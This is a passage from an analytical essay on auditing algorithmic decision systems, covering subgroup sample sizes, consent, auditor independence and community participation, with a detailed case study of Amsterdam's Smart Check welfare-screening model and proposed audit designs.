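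The teachers in Hawai'i who joined Zhao and colleagues' workshops had a more basic objection to scoring. They explained that a Hawaiian proverb or story often has no single correct version, so they judge a source partly by asking who taught its author. They also disagreed about what counts as bias. Most found an example about picking pineapples offensive because the fruit is associated with the colonisation of Hawai'i, but some saw no bias in it. An auditor could report the percentage of teachers who objected, but that figure would depend heavily on which teachers took part.

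An audit needs comparable scores if a regulator will use it to rank ten vendors, but not if residents will use it to decide whether to complain about one supermarket.

### Why a uniform sample fails small groups

Auditors can follow the same procedure for everyone and still learn much more about some people than others. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 applications at random and checks by hand whether an AI tool scored each one correctly. Speakers of a minority language make up 2% of applicants, so the sample contains about 20 of them. The tool scored six of the 20 incorrectly, an error rate of 30%.

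The usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the error rate and *n* is the number of people. For the 20 speakers, this gives:

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) = 0.20

The true error rate could therefore be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. The formula is rough for such a small group, but a more careful one gives a range almost as wide, from about 15% to 52%. If the tool had the same error rate for the other 980 applicants, the margin of error for them would be only about three percentage points.

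To find out how many speakers the auditor would need for a margin of five points, rearrange the formula:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 323

A random sample would need about 16,150 applications to include that many speakers. If only 10,000 people applied, about 200 of them would be speakers.

Comparing two groups usually takes even more data. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict risks to patients, estimates that reliably detecting a five-point gap would take roughly 8,000 patients per group. None of its 78 subgroups was that large. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

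Groups shrink quickly as auditors combine characteristics. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) calculate that, without including age, a European auditor could face 2,592 groups after combining nine ethnic backgrounds, 12 nationalities, three gender categories and three yes-or-no characteristics.

When the data cannot settle whether a system is fair, the auditor has to decide which side bears the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an "optimist", who treats a system as fair until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist", who treats it as unfair until the data show that it is fair. Suppose a tool must be right for at least 80% of every group. With data on 20 people from one group, their formulas would let the optimist pass a tool that was right about only 13 of them, while the pessimist would require 19. For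 any result from 13 to 18, the verdict depends on which approach the auditor chose.

The choice also affects the vendor's incentive to collect data. A vendor with few records about a group is less likely to fail the audit under the optimist's approach, while the pessimist's approach gives it a reason to collect more. New York's rule that auditors may omit groups below 2% is closer to the optimist's approach. Other researchers have proposed tolerating larger gaps for smaller groups, but Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people most likely to face discrimination.

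Better statistics can help only up to a point. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that if a group has just a few members, the data may never give conclusive evidence of bias, however large the gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain, which stops developers from trying to correct random noise. But the score is zero whenever the evidence is too weak, so a careless reader could take a zero as proof that the tool treats a small group fairly.

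For small groups, community input can make an audit more rigorous. The auditor can send the tool 2,000 pairs of invented applications even if only 20 speakers of the language ever applied. But whoever writes those applications has to know how speakers of that language write about themselves, and the speakers know this best. They can also report problems that a table of error rates would not show, such as a form that does not accept the letters in their names.

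### When an audit exposes the people it represents

Another solution is to sample small groups more heavily, but this puts more of their members' data at risk. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Saving Face* when testing facial analysis software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. Their test set had photographs of 80 celebrities, with 20 each of darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The collection they drew on was about 82% white and 7% Black, so to get equal numbers they had to use a larger share of the Black celebrities' photographs.

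They write that a photograph of a Black celebrity was twice as likely to end up in the test set as one of a white celebrity. Their totals suggest a much larger difference. The collection had 338,896 photographs of white celebrities and 29,613 of Black ones. If equal numbers were drawn from the whole collection, a photograph of a Black celebrity would be about 11 times as likely to be chosen.

None of the celebrities had agreed to be in a facial recognition test, and the researchers had no practical way to ask them. An opt-out would not have helped people who never learned that their faces were in the test. Respecting consent can also conflict with procedural regularity, because if some people withdrew, the test set would change and results from different years would no longer be comparable.

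Companies can do more harm when they try to make their data more diverse. Raji and colleagues describe a startup that made a deal with Zimbabwe's government to collect millions of citizens' faces from sources such as security cameras and a national facial database. Better representation in a dataset does little for people who never agreed to be included and don't benefit from it.

An audit can also lead a company to focus on the wrong problem. The table shows the largest gap in accuracy between any two of the four groups.

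| Company | Gender guessing publicly audited before? | Gap in guessing gender (percentage points) | Gap in guessing age (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.25 | 29.47 |
| Amazon | Yes | 0.50 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | No | 19.10 | 11.21 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost closed the gap on the task that earlier auditors had tested, but had large gaps on another task. This fits what happened after Gender Shades, but three companies are too few to prove that public audits caused the pattern.

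It is also debatable whether companies should have been improving gender guessing at all. Raji and colleagues argue that even accurate guesses can reinforce stereotypes and exclude people who are neither men nor women. Uber's face check locked some transgender drivers out of their accounts. One of these drivers might want Uber to stop checking faces, while an auditor who only compares error rates would recommend a more accurate check.

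People who all oppose discrimination can disagree in the same way. Geiger and colleagues describe critics of Gender Shades who worried that more accurate facial recognition would make it easier for police to watch minority neighbourhoods. Better accuracy protects someone at risk of a wrongful arrest, but it may make matters worse for someone who objects to the surveillance itself. An auditor cannot use the principle of harm mitigation to decide which of them to listen to.

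Publishing the results carries risks too. Vendors can train on a public test set, which inflates their next result. Kairos put its service behind an expensive paywall after auditors named it, and IBM withdrew facial recognition from its public software interface. These changes kept some developers from using faulty products, but made the products harder to audit while business customers might still have been using them.

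In *Saving Face*, Raji and colleagues conclude that such audits should expose blind spots, and that nobody should use a good result to justify deploying facial recognition. This is reasonable, because the people in a test set bear some risk whatever the result. They have a stronger reason to accept that risk if the audit is meant to find faults than if it is meant to give the vendor something to advertise.

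### The argument that affected people cannot be independent

A vendor might accept everything above and still object to letting rejected applicants shape the audit. The argument would go like this:

1. An auditor must have no stake in the result.
2. Affected people have a stake in the result.
3. Anyone who shapes an audit is acting as an auditor.
4. Therefore, affected people may not shape an audit.

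The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find a premise that is false.

To say that an auditor must have no stake is to confuse independence with impartiality. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines an independent auditor as one who can reach a conclusion without pressure from those who develop, operate, fund or manage the system. Rejected applicants do none of these things. They may well favour one outcome, which is a problem for impartiality, but banning any stake would exclude almost everyone, including an auditor who hopes to win another contract.

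Medical researchers have argued for years about which interests count as conflicts. *The juggling act of pharmacists in Sweden* quotes a definition under which a conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as money, tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue against treating every interest as a conflict. They recount a 2005 Scottish case in which a lifelong smoker sued Imperial Tobacco. The judge considered the company's well-paid experts less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones. Bero and Grundy would manage ordinary interests through fair representation and accountability, and reserve stricter rules for conflicts such as company money.

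There is a reasonable case for counting non-financial interests as conflicts too. *Understanding "interests"* (2025) points to growing evidence that beliefs, ambitions and personal relationships can also cause problems for doctors and researchers. According to *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues clinical guidelines, asks advisers to declare any office they hold in an advocacy group with a direct interest in the subject. A campaigner's commitment would probably count as an advocacy threat, one of the five threats on the accountants' list. A more defensible version of the premise is therefore that whoever gives the verdict must not have an interest likely to distort it.

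Affected people have a stake in the system being audited, but so do most of the people an auditor could usefully ask. ShotSpotter sells police a system of microphones that detects gunshots. In 2021, the MacArthur Justice Center examined 21 months of alerts using police records and found that 86% of police responses ended with no report of a crime. ShotSpotter commissioned a rebuttal, which argued that a gun crime could have occurred even when officers filed no report. For an earlier report, also commissioned by the company, researchers asked police whether the system was accurate and useful. Police officers know a lot about the alerts, but they have as much of a stake in the system as the people who live beside the microphones.

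The weakest premise is that anyone who shapes an audit is acting as an auditor. People can take part in at least three roles, and having a stake matters more in some roles than in others.

| Role | What a rejected applicant might do | Does a stake rule them out? |
|---|---|---|
| Witness | Describe what happened and help write test applications | No, because the auditor can check the evidence |
| Setter of criteria | Help decide that modest wording must not lower a score | No, if the criteria are public and fixed before the results |
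| Judge | Decide whether the tool passed | Yes, if they could gain personally from the verdict |

The law divides roles in a similar way. A burglary victim can testify in court and vote for a politician who promises longer sentences for burglary, but cannot be the judge in the burglar's trial.

A vendor could object that setting the criteria is a powerful role, and that if the vendor may not steer the audit, its critics shouldn't be allowed to either. Part of the answer is that the vendor, unlike applicants, controls the records, often pays the auditor, and profits if nobody finds a fault. But a well-organised campaign group could still propose only tests it expects the tool to fail. The auditor should therefore publish every proposed test, including the vendor's, and explain why it accepted or rejected each one.

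The argument shows that rejected applicants should not decide whether the tool passed, but it does not justify keeping them out of the rest of the audit. One can therefore ask for both independence and participation, as *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) does. It recommends independent audits against clearly defined standards and direct participation by the people most likely to be harmed. Four hypothetical cases show where dividing the roles this way helps and where it does not.

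### A residents' group that the vendor pays for

Suppose the vendor gives a local residents' association £20,000 a year. The association's members are real applicants, and they tell the auditor they are happy with the hiring tool.

They belong to an affected community, but the association is not independent of the auditee. Patient groups that take money from drug companies are in a similar position. *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* cites four studies in which industry-funded groups generally supported their sponsors' interests on controversial issues. A systematic review, *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry*, found that patients with industry ties who spoke publicly about drug approvals tended to favour approval, but that the effect of funding on organisations' views was unclear. Only a minority of organisations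 acknowledged the funding.

The effect is hard to measure partly because companies tend to fund groups that already agree with them. The vendor could therefore distort the audit without changing anyone's mind, by paying for a satisfied association's office while an angrier group cannot afford to send anyone to the meetings.

The auditor should still hear from the association, because its members may be telling the truth. But the audit report should disclose the vendor's funding, and the association should not choose the criteria or decide who else speaks for applicants. If an independent body distributed the vendor's money among local groups, the vendor would no longer decide which groups could afford to take part.

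### A community that wants to keep a harmful system

*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 16 queer people audited four kinds of AI system. One was a chatbot for queer teenagers, trained on transcripts of therapy sessions. The group assigned to it worried that the transcripts would contain old prejudices, that nobody had tested such chatbots properly on people in crisis, and that the privacy terms were exploitative. The participants also acknowledged that a flawed chatbot could be better than nothing for someone who has no supportive therapist or who would be in danger if they saw one.

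This shows that informed people can recognise a system's harms and still see a case for keeping it, but not how common that view is. All the participants worked in AI-related fields, each group had only half an hour for its analysis, and Pranav and colleagues did not compare the results with those of an ordinary audit.

The hiring tool could create the same dilemma. Suppose it wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants with foreign names, but the store manager used to wrongly reject 60%. These applicants might reasonably ask the supermarket to keep the tool.

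The auditor should still report that the tool fails, because the applicants' preference does not change its error rate. Their preference should affect the remedy. Switching off the tool at the repair deadline would bring back the manager, so it might be better to have someone else review the rejected applications temporarily. Harm mitigation requires comparing the system with what people would have without it, and affected people often know the alternatives best.

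People can accept a risk for themselves more easily than for others. Adults at a conference cannot consent on behalf of a suicidal 15-year-old who trusts the chatbot. Even if a community asks to keep a flawed system, the vendor should still fix the fault, because people who have no better option would presumably still prefer a system that worked.

### Two communities with opposed demands

Suppose the supermarket has 100 interviews to offer. People who left work to care for relatives want the tool to ignore gaps in employment. Warehouse workers with long, unbroken records want continuous experience to count, since it is their main qualification. If the tool ignores gaps, 12 interviews shift from other applicants to carers.

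Both groups are affected, and neither is mistaken about its interests. More data would not resolve the conflict, because the auditor already knows what each rule does. Some such conflicts are unavoidable, since a system often cannot satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness at once.

Averaging the two demands would produce a rule that neither group asked for. Giving way to the louder group would be worse, though companies already do this. One interviewee told Deng and colleagues that a complaint from researchers at a major institute would take priority over the same complaint from one community college user, and called this difference the users' "yelling power".

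The disagreement is within the community, so letting "the community" decide does not resolve it. The teachers in Hawai'i also disagreed about who should run a shared auditing tool. One workshop favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to let each school decide.

The auditor should show what each group would lose under each rule. Someone with public authority, such as a legislature or regulator, should then choose a rule, which the auditor can apply to every vendor. This protects procedural regularity, but the losing group will have taken part in the audit and not gotten what it asked for. If no public body has chosen a rule, the supermarket will choose one by default, and the auditor should at least report that it did.

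### A community that asks for silence

In the last case, the auditor finds that the tool gives lower scores to applications containing a polite phrase that speakers of a minority language often use. The town's roughly 200 speakers ask the auditor not to publish the finding, because other employers could use the phrase to identify and reject them.

Their fear is reasonable, but withholding the findings would leave speakers in other towns unaware of the problem. IPIE, an international panel that studies the information environment, wants audit findings to be public so that affected communities have a say in what happens next. Here the community would be using its say to ask that the findings not be published. If the auditor gave the speakers a veto, they would have a power over publication that the vendor is denied under the principle of operational independence.

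It helps to separate what people told the auditor from what the auditor learned about the tool. The speakers should control their own stories, letters and recordings. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend keeping the Hawai'i teachers' reports on local computers, available only to a trusted community. But the fault in the tool is a fact about the vendor's product and affects people who never spoke to the auditor.

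The auditor could therefore publish that the tool penalises a style of writing unrelated to the job, without naming the phrase, the language or the town, and give a regulator the full finding. The public report should say that the auditor left out some details and why, so that readers do not mistake the omission for a favour to the vendor. The auditor should also check that the request came from the speakers, because a vendor that funds a residents' association could encourage it to ask for silence.

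If even the shorter version would identify people, the auditor could delay publication until the vendor repairs the tool, with a fixed deadline so the vendor cannot benefit from working slowly. The repair would help with this vendor's tool, but other employers could still use the phrase to reject people.

The hardest case is when the speakers agreed to talk only if the auditor told nobody, including the regulator. The auditor should have discussed the limits of confidentiality before the interviews, but should still keep the promise once it is made. They could look for the fault again with invented applications, as part of a broad search they would have run anyway, and report it without using anyone's testimony. This would keep the speakers' stories private, but it would not protect the speakers from an employer who read the report and started looking for the phrase.

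## A worked case: Amsterdam's welfare-screening algorithm

All four demands came up in Amsterdam. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. It tested the model for bias, consulted welfare recipients, ran a live pilot in 2023 and ended the project that November. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by journalists from MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

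Smart Check went through four separate examinations rather than one third-party audit. The examiners were the city's own analysts, an advisory council of welfare recipients and advocates, an outside academic, and the journalists, who had only partial access to the data.

### What the model was for

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and the applicant may wait longer for money. According to a city policy adviser, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

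The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening and to flag fewer applications while catching a higher share of those with real problems. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

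Officials had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, a public description of the model, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the decision.

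### The council's advice to stop

The Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare and work, had up to 15 members, including welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

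The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections. The council thought it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud. It considered the use of personal data disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

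The city treated the advice to stop as advice on how to improve the design. It removed age and some other variables, then continued. The council took no further part. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said there had been "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to support the project.

The third objection soon looked justified. City councillors learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing councillors instead of asking them to vote.

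### Four measures of the same model

In May 2022, two months after the council's letter, the city's analysts found that the first model was biased against migrants and men. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

"Wrongly flag" can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* uses four measures to compare the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch citizenship.

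| Measure | What it tells you | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How many of all applicants the model flags | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | How many of the flagged applicants had done nothing to justify it | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | How many of all applicants the model wrongly flags | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | How many of the applicants not worth investigating the model flags anyway | 43.88% | 25.86% |

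Flagging an equal share of each group would satisfy "statistical parity", which New York's impact ratio also measures. The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by three of the measures, but against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch application was more likely to be a mistake.

The city chose the false positive share because it reasoned that needless investigations hurt people and that each group should bear an equal part of that burden. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) makes a similar distinction between "assistive" systems, where the worst mistake is missing someone who needs help, and "punitive" systems, where the worst mistake is picking out someone innocent. The false positive share is also practical to measure, because the city only has to follow up on the people it flagged.

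### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The last two measures have the same numerator, the number of people wrongly flagged. The false positive share divides it by all applicants, and the false positive rate divides it by the applicants not worth investigating. Dividing one measure by the other therefore gives the share of applicants who were not worth investigating:

- Non-Dutch: 17.68 / 43.88 = 0.40, so about 60% were worth investigating
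- Dutch: 13.70 / 25.86 = 0.53, so about 47% were worth investigating

These shares are called base rates. Suppose the city adjusts the model until it wrongly flags 15% of all applicants in each group. The false positive rates are then:

- Non-Dutch: 0.15 / 0.40 = 37%
- Dutch: 0.15 / 0.53 = 28%

An innocent non-Dutch applicant would still be more likely to face an investigation than an innocent Dutch one. If the city equalised the false positive rates at 30% instead, the model would wrongly flag 12% of all non-Dutch applicants and 16% of all Dutch ones. The city cannot equalise both measures while the base rates differ, unless the model never wrongly flags anyone.

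The city could in principle equalise the share flagged, the false discovery rate and the false positive share together, because the third is the product of the first two. If the model flagged 40% of each group and was wrong about 37.5% of the people it flagged in each, the false positive share would be 15% for both groups, and only the false positive rate would still differ.

Researchers had proved related results years earlier. The best-known paper, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), shows that if a given score means the same level of risk in every group, groups with different base rates cannot have the same average score. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) concludes that stakeholders face a difficult choice about which kind of equality to give up. Philosophers disagree about that choice too. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), for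 example, argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

A more accurate model can be fairer on every measure, even though it is mathematically impossible to achieve equality on all of them. A model that made no mistakes would flag 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones, which would narrow the gap in the share flagged from 18 percentage points to 13 and close the other three gaps. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in comparing the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

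The base rates are doubtful because they depend on city employees' judgements about which applications were worth investigating, which the city admitted were subjective. If employees were quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants, some of the 13-point difference comes from their bias. Of the four measures, only the share flagged does not depend on these judgements. The base rates are also far higher than the rate in ordinary casework, where staff flagged around 7% of beneficiaries.

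### The correction and the pilot

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data, or changing how much each past case counts when the model learns. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the opposite among the other applications. This weakened the link the model had learned between characteristics common among non-Western applicants and problems with an application.

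After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, the measure the city had chosen. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also grew, and the city had not checked how the model treated parents.

Before the pilot, the tests had no consequences for applicants. Staff had run the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and reinvestigated the ones it flagged, but did not act on the results. In the pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and a flag could lead to a real investigation. Sources give slightly different dates for the pilot, all between spring and late summer 2023.

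This time the model was biased in the opposite direction. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. According to the city's own analysis, its caseworkers had the same two biases before the model was introduced.

### Two evaluations of one pilot

The city and the journalists drew different conclusions from the pilot.

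| | The city's final evaluation | Lighthouse Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives | The model led to more investigations and was barely better at finding applications that deserved one |
| Bias | Inconclusive | New bias against women and Dutch applicants |

The two findings on bias may be compatible. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men (10%) and 98 of the women (12.25%). The women's rate is about 22% higher, but the difference is only 2.25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.1 points, so chance could explain it. One analyst could therefore reasonably report a new bias while another called the result inconclusive. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many of each, the difference would be 4.5 points with a margin of 4.1, and chance would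 be a less likely explanation.

The findings on performance are harder to reconcile, since false positives cannot have both risen and fallen on the same comparison. Lighthouse Reports' account is better supported because it published its code and underlying figures, while the city's public account is a short summary. Its explanation is also plausible. The model was trained on data in which over half of the cases were worth investigating, so a cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants. Raising the cut-off could have reduced the number of investigations, but it might not have removed the bias.

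A better pilot could have settled the matter by comparing the model fairly with caseworkers. The city could have sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers and the rest to the model, then had investigators check both sets without knowing whether caseworkers or the model had flagged them. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with over the same period. But according to the joint investigation, a human also reviewed each application.

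### Testing data the journalists could not see

Lighthouse Reports asked for documents, code and data in January 2023, and the city immediately released the model and its documentation. Dutch cities are often less forthcoming. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) requested impact assessments of algorithms from the ten largest municipalities, including Amsterdam, and eight missed the legal deadline.

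Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote their own tests and sent the code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this remote access as the first of its kind, as far as the newsroom knows. The totals covered three datasets, the model before and after reweighting, and eight ways of dividing applicants, including by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood. They were enough for the journalists to trace how the bias changed and discover the problem with parents.

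Lighthouse Reports could not establish that the figures were genuine, because the city could have altered the data or the results. It saw no sign of this, and the totals largely matched confidential internal reports. A more practical problem was that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier work. The city could not recreate its original split of the data for training and testing, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain.

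A cryptographic commitment could have helped with both problems. If the city had saved each dataset and published its hash when it first tested the model, the journalists could have asked it to show that the later tests used the same files. Someone independent of the city would still have had to check a sample of the records for accuracy.

### How each kind of scrutiny measures up

| | Procedural regularity | Harm mitigation | Operational independence | Community input |
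|---|---|---|---|---|
| City analysts | Partial | Strong on early testing, weak on the old process | None | Through the council |
| Participation Council | Weak | Early warning, no power to act | Partial | Strong |
| Outside academic | Weak | Early warning, no power to act | Fairly strong | None directly |
| Journalists | Fairly strong | Too late for the pilot | Strong on questions and publication, weak on data | Interviews only |

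The city's analysts measured the bias of the human process they wanted to replace, which few organisations do. They also found a serious fault before it could affect anyone. But the city's handbook advises staff to look at the results first and then agree with stakeholders on how much bias is too much, whereas procedural regularity requires them to set that threshold beforehand.

The city was also slow to correct the public record. In its Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, it lists Smart Check as out of use but still claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff. The entry does not include the pilot's results.

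The Participation Council gave its advice freely, but the city could abolish it. In December 2023 the city's executive proposed doing so, and the elected council agreed (City of Amsterdam, *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking*, 2024). The timing alone does not show that Smart Check was the reason. Under the City of Amsterdam's (2025) rules for a successor body, the executive names half of the committee that nominates new members, and former members of the Participation Council cannot join. Members of the new body may reasonably wonder how much opposition the city will tolerate.

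The council also had influence only at the design stage. Kersing (2026), in *The Digital Welfare State*, argues that a digital welfare system cannot be just unless citizens' experiences have a permanent place in its design, use and evaluation. In Amsterdam, the council had left before the city found the first bias, so its members did not help decide which measure of fairness to use or whether the pilot had passed.

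The academic was Hans de Zwart, a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, who by February 2023 had advised the city informally for nearly two years. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project, arguing that it would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. There is no sign that the city steered this advice, so he was operationally independent in the main respect.

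De Zwart's background raises a separate question about impartiality. He used to run Bits of Freedom and, according to his PhilPeople profile, co-founded the Racism and Technology Center and sits on its board. A reader could expect him to be sceptical of Smart Check, but his arguments can in principle be checked. He warned, for instance, that reweighting by nationality could leave the model biased against migrant women. The published totals don't combine gender and citizenship, so nobody outside the city can tell whether he was right.

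The journalists had the most freedom to choose questions and publish the answers, and they applied the same tests to each version of the model. They interviewed welfare recipients and advocates, but did not let them choose the tests. They published their findings in June 2025, too late to protect anyone in the pilot.

Together, the four covered much more than any one could have, but nobody was responsible for combining their work. The council's objections, de Zwart's warning about migrant women and the journalists' finding about parents could all have become tests in a single audit plan before the pilot began.

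### Could an audit have found that the purpose was wrong?

The answer depends on the audit criteria, and the council's three objections differ in this respect.

The objection to using age is one an ordinary audit could address. An auditor could check the list of variables against discrimination law and report any violation.

An audit can also find that the system was disproportionate, because proportionality is a legal test. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, reports that a Dutch court found SyRI, a system for identifying possible welfare fraud, unlawful in 2020. The court relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The objection was to the whole system, so adjusting its error rates would not have answered it.

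To assess proportionality, an auditor would compare what the city gains with what applicants lose. The low rate of fraud supports the council's position. Out of 1,000 applications, about 30 would be fraudulent. If a tool caught 24 of those and wrongly flagged only 5% of the other 970 applicants, it would flag about 49 innocent people, and about two-thirds of its flags would be mistakes.

The city could reply that its caseworkers face the same low rate of fraud, and that it built Smart Check to reduce unnecessary investigations. It could also say that some applications contain honest mistakes worth correcting before they lead to debt. These are good replies if the model works, but before the pilot, an auditor could have reported that the case for proportionality depended on an improvement the city had not yet demonstrated in practice.

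The objection about democratic control is partly factual, and an auditor can establish when elected councillors learned of the project and whether they voted on it. Even if they had voted for it and a court had found it lawful, the council could still have believed that a city should not score its poorest residents for suspicion. An auditor has no criterion for judging whether that belief is correct. In October 2023 the executive of the City of Amsterdam (2023) acknowledged that algorithms can be biased but opposed a ban. Elected councillors are the right people to settle that disagreement.

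An auditor should still report such an objection, along with the city's answer, even though no test covers it. An impact assessment would be a better place for it, since an assessor can ask whether the city should build the system at all. Amsterdam did carry out a human rights impact assessment. The weakness was that the city could hear the council's objection, change some variables and carry on without showing why the objection to the system's purpose was wrong.

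### Did the outcome prove the council right?

Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, said the possibility of a discriminatory computer system was "precisely one of the reasons" the council had opposed the pilot. The results support that fear and suggest that the city should have given more weight to the council's advice before spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

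The results do not show that the purpose was wrong, because the privacy objection would have been just as strong if the pilot had found no bias. One failed pilot, with a cut-off that was probably too low, also cannot show that every such model would fail. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, ended the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, not because it had accepted the council's view of the purpose. Elected councillors agreed the following April. This reasoning puts the burden of proof on the model, as Himmelreich and colleagues' "pessimist" would. That standard is reasonable for a tool that can lead investigators to visit someone's home, though no finite test can provide complete certainty.

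The city did not apply the same standard to its caseworkers. After the pilot, it went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch applicants. For this reason, Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the decision to stop "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said the council had always maintained this. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

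## Audit designs that try to satisfy all four demands

In Amsterdam, nobody turned the welfare recipients' objections to Smart Check into tests, and the city judged its own project. Each of the five designs below addresses part of this problem. Some are already in use, mostly outside AI.

### Hearing people first, then closing the criteria

One design puts the steps of an audit in a strict order. Affected people describe harms and propose criteria, the auditor closes the list on a published date, and testing starts only after that. Once the results are ready, the participants write a response, which the auditor publishes beside the findings.

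This eases the conflict between community input and procedural regularity. Applicants influence what the auditor tests, and the vendor of the hiring tool cannot complain that the test changed halfway through. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues also did most of their work with communities before collecting data.

The auditor has to turn complaints into criteria that can be tested against evidence. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* calls for criteria that let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion. It also cites an international standard under which criteria should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The tool looks down on us" is too vague to test, but the auditor could replace it with "Two applications that describe the same experience must score within three points of each other." That criterion doesn't cover applicants who object to machine scoring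 altogether, so their objection belongs in the published response.

The main drawback is that recruiting and meeting people could add two months. The design fails if people only work out what to object to after the closing date, so they should be able to try the system beforehand. Their response can also have no effect if whoever acts on the audit has no duty to answer it.

There is evidence for parts of this design but not for the full sequence. When New York City released its first report on automated decision systems in 2019, members of its own task force publicly criticised it. According to *Who Audits the Auditors?*, they felt the recommendations were weak and did not reflect a consensus. If the report had included their response, it would have reached the same readers. The case shows why the design might be useful but does not test whether it works.

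### Dividing the work between three groups

In a second design, affected people help set the criteria, an independent auditor establishes the facts, and a public authority decides how to respond. Applicants might propose a rule that modest wording must not lower a score. The auditor would measure whether it does, and an employment regulator would decide whether the supermarket may keep using the tool.

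This design eases the conflict between community input and independence because nobody with a personal stake gives the verdict. It also means the auditor does not have to choose between communities with opposed demands.

Certification bodies already use a weaker version. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, repeats the international rule that the people who carried out an audit must not decide on the certificate. Both groups can still work for the same certification body. Gujarat's auditors and regulator were more clearly separate, but that case provides no evidence about adding affected people.

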